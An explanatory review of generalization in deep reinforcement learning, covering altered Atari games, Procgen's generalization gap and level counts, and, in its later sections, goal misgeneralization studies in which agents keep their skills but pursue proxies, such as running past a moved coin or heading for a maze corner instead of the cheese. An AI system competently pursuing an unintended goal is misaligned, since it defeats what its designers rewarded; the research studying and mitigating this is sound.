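An easier version of a game can look as unfamiliar to a network as a harder one. In ordinary Freeway, the cars move between the four stacked frames, but when the cars are stopped, all four frames show them in the same place. Training never included such an input, so it didn't determine what the network should do. The agent could therefore fail without having relied on any particular cue.

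Even a slight unfamiliar change may be enough to lower an agent's score. Korkmaz's one-pixel shift in BankHeist neither removed a cue nor changed the rules. The Freeway results in the 2024 table also suggest this. PPO lost 11.0 points when the speeds changed and 6.8 when only the colours did. The 6.8-point loss can't be due to PPO having learned incorrectly how traffic moves.

The evidence for a shortcut is stronger in Pong because the suspected cue is specific. Delfosse and colleagues broke the link between the opponent and the ball without changing how the ball moves, and agents trained without that link learned to play well. A further test could place the opponent's paddle at misleading heights. If the agent's own paddle followed it up and down, unfamiliar images alone would be hard to accept as the explanation, because there is no obvious reason they would push the agent in one particular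 direction.

That kind of argument doesn't work for a variation that only removes something, as in Kangaroo. The low score there shows that the agent can't handle the change. But the agent may have learned a shortcut, it may never have seen such a picture, or the rewards it was trained to collect may be gone, and the score fits all three explanations equally well.

### IMPALA and the object-centric agents

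IMPALA lost less performance than the other pixel-based agents in the 2025 tests. Its training algorithm or its encoder could explain this, since it used the larger residual network while the DQN-style agents used smaller networks. A better encoder might produce features that change less when the colours or the number of objects change, whichever algorithm trains it.

The PPO results can't separate the effect of the algorithm from that of the encoder, because the paper describes PPO's encoder one way in the main text and another in the appendix. Separating the two effects would require training both PPO and IMPALA with each encoder and comparing all four combinations. Without that comparison, the result supports a conclusion only about the combination of algorithm and encoder that the paper tested.

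Object-centric agents are designed to learn from input with irrelevant detail removed. With *masks*, the agent sees the game's objects on an empty background. With *planes*, each kind of object has its own layer in the input, so the network doesn't have to tell a car from a chicken by colour. Both should help when only the background changes, and planes should also help when objects change colour.

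Neither removes the shortcut in Pong, because the opponent's paddle is a real object in the game. It stays in the input, and its height remains just as useful to the agent. The object-centric agents' scores also dropped on the 2025 variations. But these agents trained for only 40 million frames, compared with 200 million for the pixel-based agents, so the sizes of the drops aren't directly comparable.

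### Rewriting the games

*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of closed programs by rewriting more than 45 games from scratch in JAX, a Python library for fast computation on graphics cards. Researchers can edit these games directly, for example by moving Kangaroo's ladders, swapping the images of objects or turning a bonus into a penalty.

The new games also run fast enough for PPO to train from pixels for 100 million steps in less than an hour on a single A100 graphics card. This makes it practical to train an agent on thousands of altered versions of a game, which may protect against shortcuts better than looking for them one at a time.

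In the 2026 tests, PPO agents trained from pixels for 10 million steps on the normal versions of 15 games, with three runs per game. They then played modified versions without further training. Performance fell in most combinations of game and modification and rarely improved. In several games, replacing the images of objects was enough to make an agent fail, even though the gameplay stayed the same.

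Delfosse and colleagues report both the average change in performance and the average size of the change regardless of direction. The first number is the evidence that performance usually falls. They take the second, which is well above zero, as a sign that the losses are consistent collapses. It isn't enough to show that by itself, because gains count as much as losses and chance differences between episodes also push it above zero.

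JAXtari's games are close copies of the originals, but small differences in timing or collisions may remain. Delfosse and colleagues checked the rules against the original manuals with the help of language models, had people play the two versions side by side, and compared PPO's learning curves. The curves were similar, and agents found the same shortcuts in both versions of Kangaroo and BankHeist. But they warn that an agent trained in one version can't be transferred directly to the other, because small differences in the software are enough to disrupt it. This is further evidence that an agent can fail on a game that a person would consider the same.

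JAXtari doesn't include the console's modes and difficulty switches, so results on it can't be compared directly with Farebrother's. The paper also says that some modifications change the goal, the difficulty or the best way to play, which makes a drop in score ambiguous. It recommends reporting changes to graphics, rules and rewards separately, and separating modifications that make a game easier from those that make it harder. An average over all of them would combine changes that shouldn't affect how a good agent plays, such as recolouring a car, with changes that should, such as turning a bonus into a penalty.

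## Unseen levels in Procgen

When an agent's score drops in an altered Atari game, the agent may have learned too little to handle the change, or the new version may be harder. Procgen mostly avoids this problem because its training and test levels are on average about equally hard. If an agent does worse on the test levels, part of what it learned applies only to the levels it trained on.

### Two studies from 2018

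In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation*, Justesen, Rodriguez Torrado and colleagues (2018) trained A2C agents on simple versions of The Legend of Zelda, Frogger, Boulder Dash and Solar Fox. Each game came with five human-designed levels, and the team wrote a level generator for each game, with a difficulty setting from 0 to 1.

Agents trained only on the first Zelda level scored 6.97 there, out of a possible 8. On the other four human-designed levels they scored between −0.58 and 0.07, and on three of them they did worse than random play. Agents trained on a newly generated level in every episode did much better on unseen levels. After 100 million steps at the highest difficulty, they scored 4.38 on new generated levels, where the maximum was 6.87 and random play scored 0.22.

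*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov et al., 2018) introduced CoinRun to measure this effect. The game is deliberately simple so that an agent with enough levels and time could learn to play almost perfectly. An episode ends when the player collects the coin, dies or reaches 1,000 steps.

"Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning" trained PPO agents for 256 million steps on sets of 100 to 16,000 CoinRun levels, and one more agent on an unlimited set. That last agent played about two million different levels but saw none of the test levels before testing, because CoinRun has about 4.3 billion seeds. The experiment was repeated five times with new training sets, and each score is an average over 10,000 episodes.

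### The generalization gap

The generalization gap is an agent's mean return on its training levels minus its mean return on held-out levels. For a policy $\pi$ that trained on the seeds $c_1,\dots,c_n$,

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}R(\pi,c_i)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p}\big[R(\pi,c)\big]$$

where $R(\pi,c)$ is the expected return on the level with seed $c$, and $p$ gives every seed the same chance. Strictly speaking, the second term includes the training levels. With 4.3 billion seeds and 500 training levels, however, a test episode would repeat a training seed about once in 8.6 million episodes.

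CoinRun agents that used the IMPALA encoder and trained on 500 levels scored 99.16 on those levels and 80.25 on new ones, a gap of 18.91 points. Since the coin is the only reward, these scores are best read as percentages of levels completed. Across the five runs, the standard deviation on new levels was 1.07, far smaller than the gap.

| Training levels | Nature-CNN: training | Nature-CNN: new | Gap | IMPALA: training | IMPALA: new | Gap |
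|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.45 | 66.79 | 32.66 | 99.39 | 66.58 | 32.81 |
| 500 | 97.85 | 70.54 | 27.31 | 99.16 | 80.25 | 18.91 |
| 2,000 | 92.65 | 75.60 | 17.05 | 97.82 | 90.92 | 6.90 |
| 4,000 | 90.18 | 78.35 | 11.83 | 97.70 | 95.87 | 1.83 |
| 16,000 | 89.24 | 87.58 | 1.66 | 98.04 | 97.77 | 0.27 |
| Unlimited | 90.87 | 90.04 | 0.83 | 98.11 | 98.29 | −0.18 |

With 100 training levels, the two encoders do equally badly on new levels. With 500, the larger one scores almost ten points higher on new levels, even though the two training scores differ by just over one point.

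A mediocre agent can have a small generalisation gap. The Nature-CNN trained on 16,000 levels has a gap of 1.66, compared with 6.90 for IMPALA trained on 2,000 levels, yet IMPALA completes more new levels. Even random play has a gap of about zero. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) therefore recommends comparing methods by their test scores first. The gap can then break ties, or help someone who cares more about avoiding an unexpected drop in performance after training than about the highest average score.

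### The Procgen protocols

Procgen extended the CoinRun test to 16 games, with two standard set-ups:

| | Hard setting | Easy setting |
|---|---|---|
| Training levels | 500 | 200 |
| Training steps | 200 million | 25 million |
| Test levels | Full distribution | Full distribution |
| GPU time per training run | About 24 hours | About 3 hours |

Cobbe and colleagues chose 500 training levels because agents begin to generalize at around that number. Agents trained on far fewer would have little general skill to compare, and training on far more would almost eliminate the gap between their scores on training levels and unseen ones.

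Procgen also has a second test, for *sample efficiency*, meaning how quickly an agent learns from a given amount of play. The agent is both trained and tested on the full distribution of levels. It keeps encountering new levels, but there is no separate training set and so no gap between training and test scores to report. Two papers can therefore both give "Procgen scores" for PPO even though one agent trained on 500 levels and the other on an unlimited supply.

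Scores from the 2018 version of CoinRun can't be compared with later ones either. That version painted two small squares in the corner of the picture to show the player's horizontal and vertical speed. Procgen's version leaves them out, which makes the game significantly harder.

### How many levels an agent needs

For each Procgen game, Cobbe and colleagues trained PPO agents on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, with 200 million steps for every set and four runs per set. In almost every game, the agents badly overfitted the small sets. They needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between performance on training levels and on unseen ones. At the published GPU time per run, testing one set size on all 16 games takes about 1,500 GPU hours, so a fixed standard of 500 levels is much more practical than testing every set size for each new method.

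The training budget stayed the same as the number of levels grew, so an agent trained on 100 levels got two million steps on each, while one trained on 100,000 got 2,000. A good CoinRun player needs between 50 and 500 steps to finish a level, so 2,000 steps are enough for perhaps 4 to 40 attempts. The performance gap between training and unseen levels closes partly because the agent no longer has time to memorise any one level.

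Some tasks need far more training levels. The 2018 CoinRun study also included a maze game in which the agent sees only the 9×9 cells around it. With 16,000 training mazes, agents scored 99.19 on those mazes and 87.49 on new ones, and the gap didn't fall below one point until they had 64,000. This is probably because running right and jumping works in almost any CoinRun level, while a route through one maze doesn't help in the next.

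#### Why training scores can rise

In image classification, a network usually fits its training set less well as the set grows, because there is more to fit. Many Procgen games show the opposite past a certain point: agents with more training levels do better on those very levels. Numbers from CoinRun-Platforms, a harder variant with several coins scattered over a larger level, show both phases:

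| Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 14.04 | 2.22 |
| 1,600 | 10.36 | 8.91 |
| 25,600 | 12.23 | 12.21 |
| 409,600 | 15.15 | 15.18 |
| Unlimited | 15.96 | 15.89 |

Agents trained on 100 levels can memorise most of what they need. They cannot do this with 1,600 levels, and their general skill is still too weak to make up for it. Adding more levels beyond that point improves performance on both training and unseen levels.

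Cobbe and colleagues attribute the rise to an *implicit curriculum*. Generated levels vary widely in difficulty, so a large set contains many easy ones. An agent that can't yet reach the reward on a hard level learns nothing from it, because every attempt scores zero. On an easy level it sometimes succeeds by accident and learns to jump or climb. It can then get far enough on harder levels to learn from them too.

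They didn't test this directly, for example by removing the easy levels from a large set, but two other experiments support it. In each of eight Procgen games, Cobbe and colleagues picked one very hard level on which random play almost never earns a reward. PPO trained on that level alone for 200 million steps and averaged zero in all eight games. In the Frogger game, Justesen and colleagues found that agents trained only on the hardest generated levels learned nothing. Agents whose levels started easy and got harder after each win went on to win 57 percent of new levels at the highest difficulty.

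In Boulder Dash, agents trained on the same schedule did worse on hard levels than agents trained on hard levels throughout. The difficulty never rose above 0.2 because the agents on the schedule kept dying once boulders and enemies appeared. Easy levels seem to help only if they teach the skills that hard levels require.

### A fixed sequence of levels

An Atari game always presents its levels in the same order. To imitate this, Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of Procgen levels at the easy setting. Each episode began on the first level, moved to the next whenever the agent succeeded, and ended when it failed. For the test, they drew the levels at random and kept everything else the same.

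In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels but learned almost nothing about the game in general. Their scores on random levels were poor, even though their training curves looked like real progress.

The agents rarely got past the twentieth level, so in effect they trained on about 20 levels and saw the first one far more often than the rest. Agents trained on 100 levels in random order also generalise badly, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the fixed order from the effect of having so few levels. Separating them would require training agents on the same 20 levels in shuffled order.

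For Atari, the result is a warning that a rising training curve can hide memorisation. It can't establish how much a particular Atari agent has memorised, because many Atari games keep the same graphics throughout, while each Procgen level may have new backgrounds and objects. Farebrother's tests of DQN in other game modes are more direct evidence about memorisation in Atari. Adding sticky actions might not have stopped the Procgen agents from memorising levels. Cobbe and colleagues cite another team's maze experiments, in which sticky actions and random starts often failed to prevent this.

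### Larger encoders and regularization

Wider IMPALA encoders did better on new Procgen levels after training on 500, even though a larger network has more room to memorise. Multiplying the channels by $k$ multiplies the number of weights by about $k^2$, so the version with four times the channels had roughly 16 times the weights of the standard one. Cobbe and colleagues divided the learning rate by $\sqrt{k}$ to match. Over three runs each, the wider versions also learned faster when levels were unlimited. The size of the benefit differed from game to game.

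The Nature-CNN fails almost completely on Procgen, but it learned 500 training levels of the 2018 version of CoinRun almost perfectly. It seems to struggle with the greater variety of Procgen's levels, though the speed markings in the older game may also have helped it.

Cobbe and colleagues tested several standard remedies for overfitting on CoinRun agents trained on 500 levels. Dropout and ℓ2 regularization, which Farebrother used in Atari, both reduced the generalization gap, ℓ2 more so. Covering random rectangles of the picture with random colours also helped, as did batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network during training. Combining ℓ2, the coloured rectangles and batch normalization was only slightly better than using any one of them, which suggests that they address largely the same weakness.

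Making the agent's behaviour more random during training helped more than any of these. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones gave a similar improvement to increasing PPO's bonus for keeping its action probabilities spread out. However, these agents trained for 512 million steps and the ℓ2 agents for only 256 million, so the ranking of the remedies is less certain than the finding that randomness helped.

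### The 2020 competition

In 2020 the organisers of a competition at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, tested how much an agent could improve on plain PPO. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (Mohanty, Kolobov and colleagues, 2021) describes the rules and results. Entrants submitted training code instead of trained agents. The organisers ran it on the 16 public games and on four new games that no entrant had seen, with 8 million steps and at most two hours on one graphics card for each game.

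The ten finalists competed in two tracks, one with unlimited training levels and the other with 200 training levels per game. Both tracks tested the agents on 1,000 randomly sampled levels per game. The scores are normalised returns averaged over all 20 games, on a scale where 0 is roughly what an agent can get without seeing the screen and 1 is close to the maximum.

| Entrant | Unlimited levels (rank) | 200 levels (rank) |
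|---|---|---|
| TRI | 0.768 (1) | 0.608 (1) |
| MSRL | 0.670 (7) | 0.529 (2) |
| Gamma | 0.723 (3) | 0.490 (5) |
| João Schapke | 0.734 (2) | 0.445 (8) |
| Three Thirds | 0.692 (6) | 0.369 (10) |
| Organisers' PPO baseline | 0.370 (11) | 0.200 (11) |

The rankings differ greatly between the tracks. Schapke came second with unlimited levels and eighth with 200, while MSRL rose from seventh to second. Learning quickly from unlimited levels is evidently a different ability from generalizing from a few.

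TRI used phasic policy gradient, an extension of PPO that trains the policy and the return estimate partly in separate phases and so reuses more of its experience. MSRL kept the basic PPO algorithm but added ℓ2 regularization, changed the size of the encoder and carefully tuned the settings. With 200 levels, it scored more than 2.5 times as much as the baseline. The baseline used the published PPO settings but ran for less than a third of the 25 million steps that the easy protocol allows, so some of the improvement probably came from adapting those settings to a shorter run.

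Each final score was also the best of three trials, which favours methods whose results vary a lot. The 0.08 gap between first and second place is probably too large to come from this alone, but third and fourth place are only 0.025 apart.

Another entrant improved PPO by widening the encoder and averaging its final output over the image grid before the dense layer. In 2026, Trumpp and colleagues still used the standard IMPALA encoder as their baseline and found a similar change effective.

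The agent in Gamma's entry sometimes got stuck when it always took its most likely action, because a wrong action could leave the picture unchanged and the agent would then repeat it. When it sampled from its full action probabilities on unfamiliar levels, it behaved too randomly and died early. The team settled on sampling with the probabilities sharpened towards the likelier actions, and scores rose in every game.

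### Why a new level is partly hidden

Decision theory offers an explanation for Gamma's difficulty. In most Procgen games, the screen shows nearly everything a player needs. Maze, for example, shows the whole maze and the cheese, so a person who understands the game lacks no information. But an agent learns its rules from a few hundred levels, and many different rules fit those levels equally well. These rules may conflict on a new level, and the agent can't tell which one is right.

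A *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP, is a problem in which the agent sees only part of the relevant state. In an *epistemic POMDP*, the rest is hidden only because the agent's experience is limited, so the game itself may be fully visible. Training on more levels eliminates more of the wrong rules, so less remains hidden.

This uncertainty can change which policy is best. Suppose an agent without memory reaches a fork on a new level and is 60 percent confident, based on its training, that left is correct. If it goes the wrong way, it bumps into a wall and sees the same picture again.

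Suppose an agent on an unseen level must turn left or right and can retry after a wrong turn. It cannot tell which turn is correct, but left is correct in 60 percent of such levels. If it always takes its top action, it goes left every time, so it completes 60 percent of the levels and gets stuck permanently on the rest. If it instead picks left or right with equal probability on each attempt, it takes a little longer but finishes nearly all of them, since it will fail ten times in a row on fewer than one level in a thousand. On the training levels, where the agent already knows the correct turn, this randomness only wastes time, so training favours the policy that does worse on new levels. An agent with memory could beat both policies by trying left first and switching to right if left fails.

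Caution can earn a higher score when mistakes lose many points. In FruitBot, the player gains points for collecting fruit and loses more for collecting anything else. Suppose fruit adds 1 point and any other object subtracts 4. An agent that assigns a 70 percent probability to an unfamiliar object being fruit should avoid it, because collecting it has an expected value of 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5. On a training level the agent can identify every object, so it gets no practice at avoiding uncertain ones.

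Oikarinen and colleagues' results for undefended PPO fit this account. Sampling helped on unseen CoinRun levels, where a player can get stuck against an obstacle until time runs out and an occasional random jump may free it. Sampling hurt in FruitBot, where the screen scrolls by itself, so the player can't get stuck in the same way, and a random move may hit the wrong object.

The benefit of random actions during CoinRun training also fits this explanation, but there is another possible one. Random actions take an agent to places it wouldn't otherwise visit, and practice there may help it on new levels regardless of what it is uncertain about.

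One remedy is to train several agents and choose between them at random when they disagree. When they agree, the training levels probably provided enough evidence to determine the right action, and the combined agent takes the agreed action. It acts randomly only where that evidence is lacking, which is more precise than adding the same amount of randomness everywhere.

### Seeing and acting in one score

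A low score on new levels doesn't show what the agent found difficult. In Plunder, the player must sink ships that match a target shown in the corner. An agent may fail because it can't tell which ships match, or because it hasn't learned when to fire.

In *Diagnosing and exploiting the computational demands of videos games*, Govindarajan, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced the Learning Challenge Diagnosticator, a tool that measures a game's perceptual and reinforcement learning demands separately. To measure the perceptual demands, they trained PPO agents on the ordinary game image, on a version that separated objects from the background, and on one that labelled every kind of object. If the labels greatly improved scores on new levels, perception was a large part of the game's difficulty.

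To measure how hard it is to learn what to do, researchers gave agents the labelled picture and withheld rewards at random. They multiplied each remaining reward by $1/p$, where $p$ is the fraction of rewards kept, which left the average reward and the best policy unchanged. A game counted as hard in this respect if sparser rewards greatly reduced the agent's scores.

| | Learning from reward: easier | Learning from reward: harder |
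|---|---|---|
| Seeing: easier | BossFight, Chaser, FruitBot, Heist, Jumper, Miner | BigFish, Leaper |
| Seeing: harder | CaveFlyer, Climber, CoinRun, Dodgeball, Ninja, Plunder, StarPilot | Maze |

"Easier" and "harder" are relative to the rest of Procgen. The second measure also covers only sensitivity to rare rewards, one of several reasons a policy may be hard to learn.

The division did predict where a specific improvement would help. Govindarajan and colleagues trained a separate network to pick out moving objects and used it to process the picture before the agent saw it. This improved scores significantly in the half of Procgen's games where seeing was hard, but averaging over all the games largely hid the benefit.

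### What one seed controls

If an agent fails on new levels of Ninja, the cause may be an unfamiliar background or an unfamiliar arrangement of ledges. The standard test can't separate these causes, because a new seed changes both the background and the ledges.

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* calls a level generator like Procgen's a black box, because the researcher chooses a seed but cannot directly control the level it produces. The only real choice in such a test is the number of training levels. If each factor in a level had its own control, a researcher could also test the agent on values outside the training range or on new combinations of familiar values.

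For example, levels in Leaper, Procgen's version of Frogger, tend to have many lanes of water when they have many lanes of road. A researcher might want to know whether an agent trained mostly on levels where road and river widths are correlated can handle a wide road followed by a narrow river. The standard test has no setting for generating levels with that combination, so the researcher would have to search for suitable seeds or edit the code. Procgen is open-source, and Govindarajan's team edited it to replace the graphics and change the rewards.

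### New levels from the same generator

Procgen tests agents on new levels of the same kinds they trained on. The survey classifies the suite as varying the starting state and visuals, while each game's rules and rewards stay fixed. BossFight is a slight exception because its generator also sets the boss's health and the number of rounds. The games are also deterministic, so a high score on unseen levels is not direct evidence of how an agent would cope if its actions occasionally failed.

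A good score may not even carry over to other levels of the same game. Justesen's Frogger agents won 57 percent of the hardest generated levels but never won on any of the five human-designed levels. One of those five starts with a river on the player's own row, which the generator never produces. The other four look much more like the generated levels, and Justesen and colleagues couldn't explain why the agents failed on them too.

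Transfer was much better in Solar Fox, where an agent trained on hard generated levels scored 22 out of 32 on the first human-designed level and 26 out of 34 on the third, though this result comes from a single training run. Results from the two games suggest that performance on a generator's levels poorly predicts performance on levels from other sources, and Procgen has no human-designed levels to test this. An agent can also rely on anything the generator never varies, such as the position of CoinRun's coin at the far right, without scoring lower on unseen generated levels.

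## Competent play for the wrong goal

Standard CoinRun always puts the coin at the far right, so even a near-perfect score on unseen levels can't show whether an agent's goal is to reach the coin or just to run right.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues separated the two goals by moving the coin, and they altered two other Procgen games similarly (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In the altered games, their agents kept their skills but used them to pursue something other than what was rewarded. Langosco and colleagues first called such cases "objective robustness failures". They later adopted the name *goal misgeneralization* from Shah, Varma and colleagues at DeepMind (*Goal Misgeneralization*, 2022).

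All the game agents in the 2021 study learned with PPO and used the IMPALA encoder, without memory or stacked frames. They trained for 200 million steps at the hard setting on 100,000 levels, compared with the 500 training levels allowed in Procgen's standard test. Agents trained on 100,000 levels usually play new levels about as well as familiar ones, so unfamiliar layouts are an unlikely reason for failure.

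### The moved coin

The coin was next to the wall at the right end of the level in training, but at a random reachable place in the test. The agent still got past the enemies and obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin too and continued to the end of the level. This happened in each of several training runs.

An agent that runs right picks up many coins by accident, so the share of coins collected means little without a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent in the same way in *CoinRun* and tested it on 50,000 levels where the coin had been moved. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them, compared with 55.50 percent for a program that chose at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right. With so many levels, the difference is not due to chance in which levels were drawn, but a trained agent is also better at staying alive,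 which could explain it. On one level, the trained agent jumped against the right-hand wall indefinitely with the coin visible behind it.

In a cleaner check, Shah and colleagues made the coin invisible, and their agent's average reward hardly changed. They used a different learning algorithm, V-MPO, and a network with memory, so the failure isn't limited to PPO. Langosco and colleagues found a slightly weaker effect, in that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would. The coin may have influenced that agent somewhat, though far too little to make it turn back.

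### Two mazes and a hunt for keys

In the standard Maze game, the cheese is at a random spot. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on mazes with the cheese always in the top right corner, then tested it on the standard game. The agent went to the corner and ignored the cheese.

A second maze experiment removed location as a cue. The agent trained on mazes with a yellow diagonal line at a random spot, and reaching the line earned the reward. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, so the agent could match the colour or the shape but not both. It went for the yellow gem in 89 percent of 102 trials, excluding those where the red line blocked the way to the gem.

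Keys and Chests is an adaptation of Procgen's Heist in which each chest takes one key to open and only opening a chest earns a reward. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful, but test levels reversed that ratio. In the test levels, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in its own inventory display.

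Langosco and colleagues don't report a failure rate for Keys and Chests, only that the return was much lower on the test levels. That comparison is hard to interpret unless the agent can open as many chests in the test levels as in the training levels. Collecting spare keys only wastes time, so this failure is milder than running past the coin, except when the inventory display distracts the agent from the remaining chests.

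### How much variety changes the goal

CoinRun agents improved greatly when just 2 percent of training levels had a randomly placed coin, and more random placement helped further. Shah and colleagues instead trained an agent with the coin 80, 90 or 100 percent of the way along the level, and it then collected coins placed anywhere.

The maze agent needed much more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the top right corner and enlarged the region from one training run to the next. Agents did better as the region grew, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

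One possible reason is that a CoinRun agent that runs past the coin usually gets no reward, whereas a maze agent that goes to the corner before looking for the cheese loses only a little time. Training therefore puts little pressure on the maze agent to change. Neither team tested this explanation.

### Telling a lost skill from a wrong goal

An agent in an unfamiliar setting may also lose its skill, which Langosco and colleagues call a *capability failure*. They count a CoinRun episode as a capability failure if the agent dies or gets stuck, and they measured these failures on levels like those used in training. On levels where the coin had been moved, they counted an episode as goal misgeneralization if the agent reached the end without the coin. Their conference slides describe a capability failure they produced on purpose by changing the contrast of the image the agent sees.

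Reaching the end of a level full of hazards takes skill, so the moved-coin failures are not capability failures. But the goals "go right" and "go to the wall at the end" would both produce them. To distinguish the two, Langosco and colleagues let the agent walk through the end wall. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept going right through it, which suggests that it was following a direction of travel. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which uses the experiment as its example of goal misgeneralization, instead describes the agent as going to the coin's original location.

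PPO uses the network's estimate of future return in training but not to choose actions. This estimate peaked just before the agent passed through the wall, where the coin had been in training. Across 950 pictures, it was much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. The network's policy and its return estimate had therefore learned different proxies for the coin.

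Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal test, which compares two explanations of a path $\tau$ through the game:

$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_{R}p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\mathrm{agt}}(R),\qquad p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_{d}p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\mathrm{dev}}(d)$$

The left-hand sum treats the path as an attempt to reach some goal $R$, and the right-hand sum treats it as the output of a fixed rule $d$ that has no goal. The weights $\eta$ are the tester's prior probabilities for each goal and rule. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns little reward in the new setting while $p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ is on average larger than $p_{\mathrm{dev}}$. The experiment used a 20×20 grid where each goal is a square to reach. In the table, a lower number means the explanation fits better.

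| Path | $-\log p_{\mathrm{agt}}$ | $-\log p_{\mathrm{dev}}$ | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the usual place after the goal has moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Wanders after the start has moved | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reaches the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The test classifies all four paths correctly. But Langosco and colleagues constructed the paths by hand, so this checks the definition and adds no evidence about the Procgen agents. They acknowledge that the sums soon become impossible to compute in larger games.

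Shah and colleagues add the condition that the agent must also be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. They provisionally count an agent as capable of a task if it could learn to do the task well with a little extra training. This condition excludes an agent that runs past the coin because it could never learn to reach that ledge.

### Did the reward ever specify the coin?

Nothing in the CoinRun agent's training favoured the coin over the right-hand end of the level. One can object that the reward therefore never specified the coin, and that the experimenters chose one of two equally good interpretations and counted the other as a failure. This objection is hardest to answer in the yellow-line experiment, where Langosco and colleagues themselves call the choice of the gem a failure only if the agent was meant to collect lines.

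Shah and colleagues reply that the feedback was incomplete but never incorrect. A badly written reward function gives high scores to behaviour that nobody wanted, but CoinRun's function rewards reaching the coin wherever it lies. An agent that runs past a moved coin therefore scores badly on the same function it was trained with. The feedback was incomplete because of the training levels, so the remedy is to change those levels and leave the reward function alone.

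The objection is partly right, because the reward and the training levels together did leave the goal open. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves more generally that this can lead to the wrong goal. Suppose two goals have the same optimal policies in every training situation but conflict elsewhere, and training may produce any capable agent that is optimal in those situations. Then training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal. The proof shows only that this can happen. How often it happens depends on which goal is easier for the network and the algorithm to learn.

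The objection has less force where training did contain evidence about the goal. In Keys and Chests, no key ever earned a reward. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in a small grid game. The agent gains a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it, while shields destroy monsters but earn no points. They trained the agent on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step episodes, it kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, when it could have collected apples. The training rewards did distinguish apples from shields, but too rarely to correct the habit.

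### What a maze network represents

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) examined one of Langosco's maze networks, which had trained with the cheese somewhere in the top-right 5×5 squares. They tested it on about 5,000 mazes in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4 percent of them, so this network does not simply go to the corner.

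A statistical model based on three distances, including the one from the fork to the cheese, predicted correctly in 82.4 percent of mazes whether the agent would reach the cheese. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese mattered even after Mini and colleagues accounted for the number of steps, so cheese that looks close in the picture attracts the agent even when it is behind a wall.

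A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of numbers. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels whose high values track the cheese's location. To test whether these channels affect the agent's moves, they replaced the channels' values with values from other mazes. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place.

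The researchers could also steer the agent. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent it towards the matching part of the maze, although some places were out of reach. Moving the real cheese worked better, which suggests that other parts of the network also track the cheese's location. An agent that walks away from the cheese may therefore still represent where the cheese is, which supports the view that such failures are not failures to perceive the cheese.

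### Colour, shape and earlier goals

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied which goal an agent learns when several fit its training. They trained PPO agents in their own 8×8 mazes to reach one object, such as a red cross, and trained some of them further on a second object. They then tested each of the 108 agents in their main analysis on 276 pairs of objects, with 100 episodes per pair.

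The agents' choices were far from random. For each agent, Brown and Young used three-quarters of the object pairs to give every object a score. In about 90 percent of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the reverse of what the yellow-gem experiment found. That experiment compared only one pair of objects, in a different maze with different pictures, so it can't establish that agents in general prefer colour.

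Agents also kept preferences from earlier training. An agent that had first learned to seek one shape still favoured it after training on another object. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned little about what was new in the second object. Two agents that both succeed at their latest task may therefore behave differently on new objects because their earlier training differed.

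### Choosing the training levels

The 2 percent result suggests fixing this by adding levels on which the right and wrong goals conflict, but a designer who hasn't noticed the wrong goal doesn't know which levels those are. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) tried to find such levels automatically.

Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and the intended goal and the wrong goal conflict on a fraction α of training levels. A policy that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1 on each of those levels and nothing on the rest, so its average loss is at most α. If training stops once a policy's average return is within ε of the best, and α is no larger than ε, training may stop at this policy. For example, if the goals conflict on 1 percent of levels and ε is 0.02, the policy meets the stopping criterion.

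Their alternative uses *regret*, which is how far a policy $\pi$ falls short of the best possible return on a level $\theta$:

$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta)$$

An adversary picks the levels with the most regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent ignores the cheese, regret is highest where the cheese is far from the corner, so such levels fill the training set. Picking the levels with the lowest return would work less well, because the adversary could choose unsolvable mazes. A policy that can see the whole level could in principle have zero regret everywhere, so one whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return on any mixture of levels.

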